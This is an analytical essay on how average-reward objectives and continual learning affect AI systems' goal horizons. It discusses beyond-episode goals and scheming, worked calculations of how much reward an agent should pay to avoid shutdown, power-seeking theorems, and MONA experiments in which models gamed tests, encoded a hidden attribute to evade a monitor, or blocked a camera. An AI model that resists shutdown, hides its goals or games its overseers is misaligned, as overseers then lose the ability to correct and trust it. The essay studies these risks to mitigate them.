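They propose *deviation regret* instead, which Behdin and colleagues also recommend. It measures how much more reward an agent could have expected by changing its behaviour in a systematic way, starting from the situations it actually reached. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, and let $\sigma$ be the agent's learning rule, which picks a policy on the basis of that history. A deviation $\phi$ replaces each policy the rule picks with another one. For example, $\phi$ might substitute the same fixed policy every time. The regret for not having used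 $\phi$ over $T$ steps is

$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_t\right]\right).$$

The left-hand expectation is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps if the agent applies the deviation from now on, and the right-hand expectation is the same reward if it carries on as before. An agent is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation approaches zero.

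Suppose an agent on the three-state loop always stays in A, and the deviation is to leave A every time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a large $H$, leaving is worth 17.93 and staying is worth 10, so the regret is 7.93 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the regret is −0.29, so the deviation looks worse, although leaving would double the agent's average reward. Bowling and Elelimy choose $H$ so that rewards beyond it have almost no weight. They also mention setting $\gamma$ to 1 and using $H$ to determine how far ahead the agent should look. Staying then has the larger sum when $H = 1$, which covers two rewards, and leaving does when $H = 2$, which covers three.

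Evaluation by deviation regret can therefore continue forever even though each comparison covers only a limited period ahead. An agent can be a continual learner in these researchers' full sense and still have a horizon of minutes.

Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections to the measure. The first is that nobody can know what would have happened under a deviation. They reply that an agent whose choices are random enough will sometimes act as the deviation would have, and reweighting those outcomes gives an unbiased estimate. The second is that a deviation used throughout would also have led the agent into different situations. They deliberately leave this effect out and ask only how much the agent would have preferred the deviation in the situations it actually reached. The third is that the measure cannot rank agents, because it evaluates each agent only in the situations that agent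 reached, and these differ between agents. They accept this and suggest that benchmarks may still need the expected discounted reward.

Judging an agent only on the situations it reached is a serious weakness when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent on the loop drops through the trapdoor on its first step and earns 1.5 per step in D forever, when it could have averaged 2. The first step may add regret, but every later step adds zero because no deviation makes a difference in D. The average regret therefore falls towards zero as $T$ grows, and the agent counts as hindsight rational. Its average reward would stay at 1.5, below the 2 it could have earned, however long the run. The researchers designed deviation regret for a world with irreversible events, but over a long enough run it gives almost no weight to a decision that causes such an event.

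## What a longer horizon would mean for an AI system's goals

An average-reward objective counts rewards at every future date, but the goals of a system trained on it may not reach that far. The objective affects the system only through updates, which depend on rewards that have already arrived and on estimates of later ones. A model can also acquire goals that training never directly rewarded, so its goals may reach further into the future than those rewards and estimates do.

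### A month and a trillion years

Carlsmith imagines a model trained on episodes that last a calendar month, so that each update can depend on what an action caused up to a month later. This training punishes the model for ignoring next week, but it cannot do so for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because no update depends on anything so late. A month-long episode is 8,640 times as long as a five-minute one, but a trillion years is 12 trillion times as long as a month. Even if a system had learned from average reward for ten years, a trillion years would be 100 billion times as long as its training.

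Training also works against such a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the month, unless the model is scheming. Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that, besides a goal, a schemer may need beliefs about distant consequences, the habit of attending to them and practice in reasoning about them, which a month-long task develops better than a five-minute one. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to end up optimizing over the indefinite future. He considers whether simplicity could explain this, but "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

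Long episodes can be dangerous even if the model's goals don't extend beyond the episode. In a month-long episode, a model whose only goal is reward within the episode has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if the attempt would increase its reward before the month ends.

An average-reward critic can make a policy account for future consequences, but an action's effects count for less as they fade, and only permanent changes count indefinitely. For the machine that switches between running and stopped with probability 0.001 per step, a repair's effect on expected reward shrinks to about two billionths of its initial size after 10,000 steps.

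### How a goal could outgrow the episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal. In the more common account, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to scheming, and scheming comes later. A model that learns to collect gold coins might want coins at any time, because nothing in its training distinguished this from wanting coins only in the current episode. Goals may not have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematical problem may still care after the five minutes whether anyone solves it.

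In the other story, gradient descent lengthens the goal because a longer one earns more reward. Suppose a model understands that it is in training and is curious only about the present episode, and this curiosity sometimes lowers its reward. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over centuries, it would have a reason to behave perfectly now, so that training left its curiosity intact. But gradient descent moves in tiny steps, each of which has to raise the reward, and a curiosity that lasts slightly longer probably gives the model no reason to behave this way. Carlsmith compares lengthening the goal in such steps to trying to make a man who wants to spend time with his family devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't rule this out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as they are about the evolution of the eye.

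Average-reward training matters more for the first story because it removes one way to correct a model whose goal extends beyond the episode. Suppose an episode lasts a day and the trainer offers the coin collector one coin today or ten tomorrow. If its goal covers only today's coins, it takes the one. If its goal covers coins at any time, it waits for the ten, and the trainer can penalize that choice. In a continuing task scored by average reward, waiting is the correct choice, so the test no longer distinguishes a goal that extends to tomorrow from one that extends over all time.

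Even in episodic training, Carlsmith expects this remedy to work reliably only before the model understands its situation. After that, a model with a long-term goal might take the single coin to hide its goal.

### What the critic contributes

Realists about goals think a goal is something inside the network that directs the rest of the system. In an extreme version of this view, the network has a "goal slot" whose contents training could replace, and a separate engine that would immediately pursue whatever the slot contained. Carlsmith doubts that human minds have this structure. Reductionists, such as Belrose and Pope, think a goal is a summary of how the system behaves in different situations.

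On the realist view that a system's values are in its critic, which Herd holds, replacing a discounted critic with a differential one changes those values. At a switching probability of 0.001, the extra value of a running machine is 83.5 with a discounted critic at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 with a differential one. How much this affects behaviour depends on whether the system uses the critic to choose actions. Lyft's matching system does, because its value estimates are part of the score for every possible trip. In an actor-critic method such as PPO, the critic is used only to train the policy, so developers can delete it before release without changing how the system acts.

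REINFORCE doesn't need a critic. Without one, a realist about goals has to look for the goal in the policy network, which may not have stored the horizon of the returns or estimates used to train it.

Two policies could behave identically in training, both always paying 200 to repair a stopped machine. One learned this from a differential critic, which valued the repair at 500. The other learned it at $\gamma = 0$, with an immediate bonus of 300 for every repair. If the developer then gives both policies a machine that switches with probability 0.1, for which a repair brings only 5, a system that works out long-run consequences should stop paying, while one that has learned to repair whatever is stopped will carry on. The policy trained by the differential critic could also be a system of the second kind.

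On the reductionist view, the results of many such tests are all there is to know about the horizon of the system's goals. The type of critic used in training is evidence about what those results will be, but it is weak evidence if the system has never encountered cases where near and distant consequences conflict.

If an actor-critic system kept updating its policy after release, developers could no longer delete the critic, because the updates depend on it. The critic's estimates would continue to shape behaviour for as long as the system ran.

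### A switch in state A

Permanent shutdown is the case in which the choice of objective makes the largest difference. Add a switch to the three-state loop that moves the system into a state called Off, where it stays forever and earns 0 per step. Someone is about to press the switch while the agent is in A. The agent can prevent this by giving up some reward at once, after which it continues from A as before. The most it should pay is what it would otherwise lose:

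| Objective | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Average reward | No limit |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 197.99 |
| Undiscounted episode, 1,000 steps left | 1,999 |
| Undiscounted episode, 10 steps left | 19 |
| Episode over | 0 |

An agent that maximizes average reward would turn down a one-time reward of any size for entering Off, because the loop has a gain (long-run average reward per step) of 2, Off has a gain of 0, and a one-time reward changes neither. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) explains more generally that an agent trained on an open-ended game will probably avoid actions that end the game, because it cannot affect its reward afterwards.

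An agent can have a strong incentive to stay on even if its task ends. With 1,000 steps left, the episodic agent should give up ten times as much reward to stay on as the discounted agent, whose task never ends. In a month-long episode with one step per second, the amount the episodic agent should give up would start at about 5.2 million and reach zero only when the episode ended.

The objectives also differ in how much the timing of a shutdown matters. For the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, preventing a shutdown due in 99 steps is worth about 73 now, and preventing one due in 999 steps is worth less than 0.01. The average-reward agent should still give up any finite amount of reward to prevent either one. But it treats a pause very differently from a shutdown. If the switch turned the system off for 999 steps and then returned it to A, the gain would stay at 2 and the loss in differential value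 would be 1,998. The discounted agent would lose 197.98, practically the same as it would lose from a permanent shutdown.

Developers would also need different deterrents. A single penalty of 200 for resisting shutdown is enough at $\gamma = 0.99$, but no single penalty is enough under average reward, where the penalty would have to recur forever and average more than 2 per step. Developers could instead attach a reward to Off, but if that reward were 2.1 per step, the agent should try to get itself switched off.

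These figures assume that the agent has an accurate value estimate for Off. A permanently shut-down system collects no further experience, so it never observes the endless zero rewards used in the calculation. Its estimate has to come from the designer or from generalization. A network that has experienced only temporary pauses, lasting 50 steps on average, might treat Off as another pause and assign a value of about 100 to avoiding it.

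Under discounting, how the developer labels a shutdown determines whether the learner learns to avoid it. If the developer marks it as a termination, the learner uses a value of 0 for what follows and learns to avoid a loss of about 198. If the developer marks it as a truncation, the learner bootstraps from the state before the shutdown, so the shutdown appears to cause no loss.

Under average reward, treating shutdown as a termination gives no meaningful comparison between shutting down and continuing, because differential values have no fixed zero. Suppose A, B and C have values of −2, 0 and 2, and the value after termination is 0. From A, pressing the switch and leaving for B are then both worth −2. Adding 10 to the values of A, B and C gives an equally valid set, but pressing the switch is now worth 10 less than leaving for B.

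A developer could instead add simulated records of time spent in Off, each with a reward of 0 and a transition back to Off. If the developer holds the reward rate at 2, the temporal-difference error is −2 every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, each record lowers the estimate for Off by 0.2, without limit. A thousand records lower it by 200 and a million by 200,000, so the strength of the learned aversion depends on how many records the developer includes. Average-reward learning therefore does not automatically produce an unlimited aversion to shutdown, even though such an aversion is optimal under its objective.

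### What the theorems on power establish

How much reward an agent gives up by avoiding Off depends on the rewards in the loop. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked how often avoiding shutdown is optimal across many different reward functions.

Suppose one button switches the agent off for good, while another opens a corridor to nine rooms where it can stay. Every place, including Off, has a different reward per step. To maximize average reward, the agent should settle in the best place where it can stay. Across all possible arrangements of these rewards, Off is the best place to stay in one out of ten, so the agent should choose the corridor in the other nine. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent compares only Off and the corridor, and each is better in half of the arrangements, so the preference for keeping options open comes from the longer horizon.

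Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They compare two sets of long-run outcomes, the larger of which contains a copy of the smaller with different states. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A shutdown state is only one long-run outcome because the agent can't leave it, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid it when the agent could settle in other states. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it average-optimal to avoid immediate death, including functions unrelated to the game's score.

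The proof covers exactly optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. It weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards with a purpose. It also covers only where the agent ends up, so it does not show that a robot will avoid briefly passing through a place where it could idle forever. For discount factors slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

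They warn that learned policies are rarely optimal. In an example from their appendix, one state offers an astronomically large number of actions, exactly two of which lead to valuable extra options. An optimal agent would go to that state for those two actions, but a trained agent would almost certainly never find them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the warning but holds that the key conclusions extend beyond optimal policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has also argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize, and it treats whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost as an open question.

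In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and assume that the agent has learned one of them. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. The proof doesn't require an optimal policy, so it comes closer to describing trained agents, but it does assume that training produces a goal, which a reductionist questions.

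In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that even if power helps with most goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it no matter what they must sacrifice. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

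The shutdown calculation supports part of this objection, since avoiding Off is a much weaker result than taking over the world. But it also shows that competing values work differently over an unlimited horizon. Even if an agent lost a million units of reward for deceiving its operator once to stay on, its gain would still be 2. Under average reward, a scruple changes what an optimal agent does only if violating it reduces reward permanently.

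Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and reports that it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that language models understand instructions far better than the simple agents in earlier examples of misdirected goals. But a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act after months of training on the outcomes of its work.

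### Longer goals without a longer objective

Learning after release could also give a system longer-term goals, even without an average-reward objective. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence on agents built from language models, describes several ways this might happen.

The work itself is one influence on what an agent learns after release. Developers can choose training tasks that don't encourage bad habits, but a released agent learns from whatever job it has. That job may encourage bad habits, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time. Many jobs last for weeks, and the sequence suggests that this could push agents towards planning around consequences. Even a job that long could still be an ordinary episode that ends when the work is done.

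An agent's goals could also change through reflection. The agent might notice that being helpful conflicts with being honest, or meet a situation in which human preferences are unclear, and reconsider what it is aiming for. Developers may encourage this. Anthropic's constitution, for example, asks its Claude models to reflect on their core values and to say if they come to disagree with them. Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. This process could remove details such as time limits, so that "finish this customer's project well" becomes "have projects turn out well".

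Until recently, a model lost its conclusions about its values when a conversation ended, but an agent with lasting memory can keep them. According to the sequence, other researchers disagree about whether agents will question their highest-level goals. Carlsmith adds that people who reflect on their values often choose to focus on the near term, and he worries that alignment researchers who care about the far future assume every rational agent would come to care about it too.

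Values could also spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. Alex Mallen, whose argument the sequence summarizes, points out that an agent with long-term goals has a reason to influence later copies, unlike an agent that cares only about its present task. Suppose one copy in a fleet of 10,000 acquires a long-term goal, and each copy that has it passes it on to an average of 1.1 copies the next day. After about seven weeks, a hundred copies have it. This growth involves no reward, and the weights may stay fixed.

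Direct evidence of such spreading is limited. The sequence cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online. Other people then use those prompts to bring out the same persona. A shared memory would let personas spread without people passing on the prompts.

How serious these changes become depends on where the system stores what it learns. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within one conversation, through an external store, and through changes to the model's weights. If the external store holds text notes, developers can read and delete them, which makes a changed goal easier to notice and remove than one in the weights, although an agent can also copy notes more easily.

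Training on a very short-horizon objective can still change a system's behaviour over a long period. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, including when it should refuse. Even if each update counted only the user's reaction to a single reply, after six months the assistant would differ from the one that evaluators tested. The updates would change what the assistant tends to do without necessarily giving it any goal about the future.

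### Learning without end under a bounded horizon

Developers can let a system learn indefinitely and still limit how far ahead it is trained to look. The simplest method is a discount factor, which gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. Because the weight shrinks gradually, a large enough reward can still matter from far away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of a million that arrives in 1,000 steps is worth about 43 now. Discounting also makes the agent ignore benefits that take too long to arrive, as when it stays in A because the loop has 300 states.

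Another method is to limit credit to the current session. The learner updates after every session but assigns zero value to anything that happens later, much as Cursor Tab's objective counts only the current request. A shortcut then increases the learner's return whenever the extra work falls in a later session, and writing notes for next week adds nothing. The limit fails if the learner bootstraps across the end of a session. Selecting among versions of the learner can also weaken the limit, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested.

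Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine an episodic objective with a physical barrier. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. BoMAI plans only for reward in the current episode. Those rewards are final by the time it could influence anything outside, so gaining power there would not help it get more of them.

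BoMAI nevertheless keeps learning across episodes. It updates its beliefs after each observation and plans each episode with the world-model it considers most probable. To explore, it sometimes hands control to a human mentor for a whole episode, and it does this less often as it has less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit it collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

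Cohen and colleagues also identify a gap in their design. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. It could then trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter the memory. To prevent this, they penalize world-models that need a lot of memory to predict events within an episode, on the assumption that modelling changes outside the room takes extra memory. With a strong enough penalty, BoMAI will probably become unambitious eventually, but the proof doesn't cover its behaviour before then. Their evidence for the assumption is indirect. Among well-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

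BoMAI is far too demanding to run, because its set of possible world-models has to include the true one. The operator can also reward a convincing argument that is wrong. If the operator opens the door early, BoMAI loses up to 1 unit of reward for each remaining step, so it has some reason to keep the operator in the room, but only until the episode ends. For a deployed assistant, the greater difficulty is isolation, because an agent that browses the internet can affect the outside world and be rewarded for the results before its episode ends.

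### Far-sighted approval for short-sighted learners

A practical alternative leaves the foresight to a human or AI overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The learner maximizes only the reward for its current step,

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. On the three-state loop, staying in A earns 1 and leaving earns 0, so a myopic learner stays. If an overseer who understands the loop adds an approval of 2 for leaving, the learner leaves and averages 2 per step from the environment. If the overseer approves of accepting a shutdown, no future reward weighs against it.

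The method is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its developers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

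In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

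Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training, so it may not have learned to hide the information to escape the monitor that penalized such mentions. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information.

In the last setting, a simulated agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Agents trained with longer optimization horizons were more likely to do this, and the fully myopic agent did not learn to. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some intermediate horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

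These experiments show that the mechanism works where a hack needs several steps. They are weaker evidence about long jobs, since both language-model settings had only two steps and the researchers designed all three experiments so that hacking would earn more reward.

For intermediate horizons, the learner optimizes rewards over a fixed number of steps and relies on approval after that. Unlike a discount factor, this gives no direct weight to rewards beyond the cutoff, however large they are. Those rewards can still have an indirect effect, because they shape the agent's later actions, some of which fall before the cutoff.

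The overseer has to base its approval on a prediction, without using the actual outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced that prediction with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved from the summary. The model in training learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the copy, and the hacking returned. This is a serious limitation for systems that learn on the job, because their developers will want to use the outcomes that come in. A company that corrects its overseer using the results of the agent's earlier work may gradually reintroduce the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

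MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The method also lowers performance, because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. An agent trained this way would probably never have found AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to experts. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

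Like the other methods, MONA limits what training rewards but does not determine the system's goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model whose character comes from other training may still pursue multi-step hacks, even if MONA training gives it no incentive to. A long-term goal that a model acquired earlier, or read in a shared memory, could survive myopic training as long as it never lowered the reward for any step.
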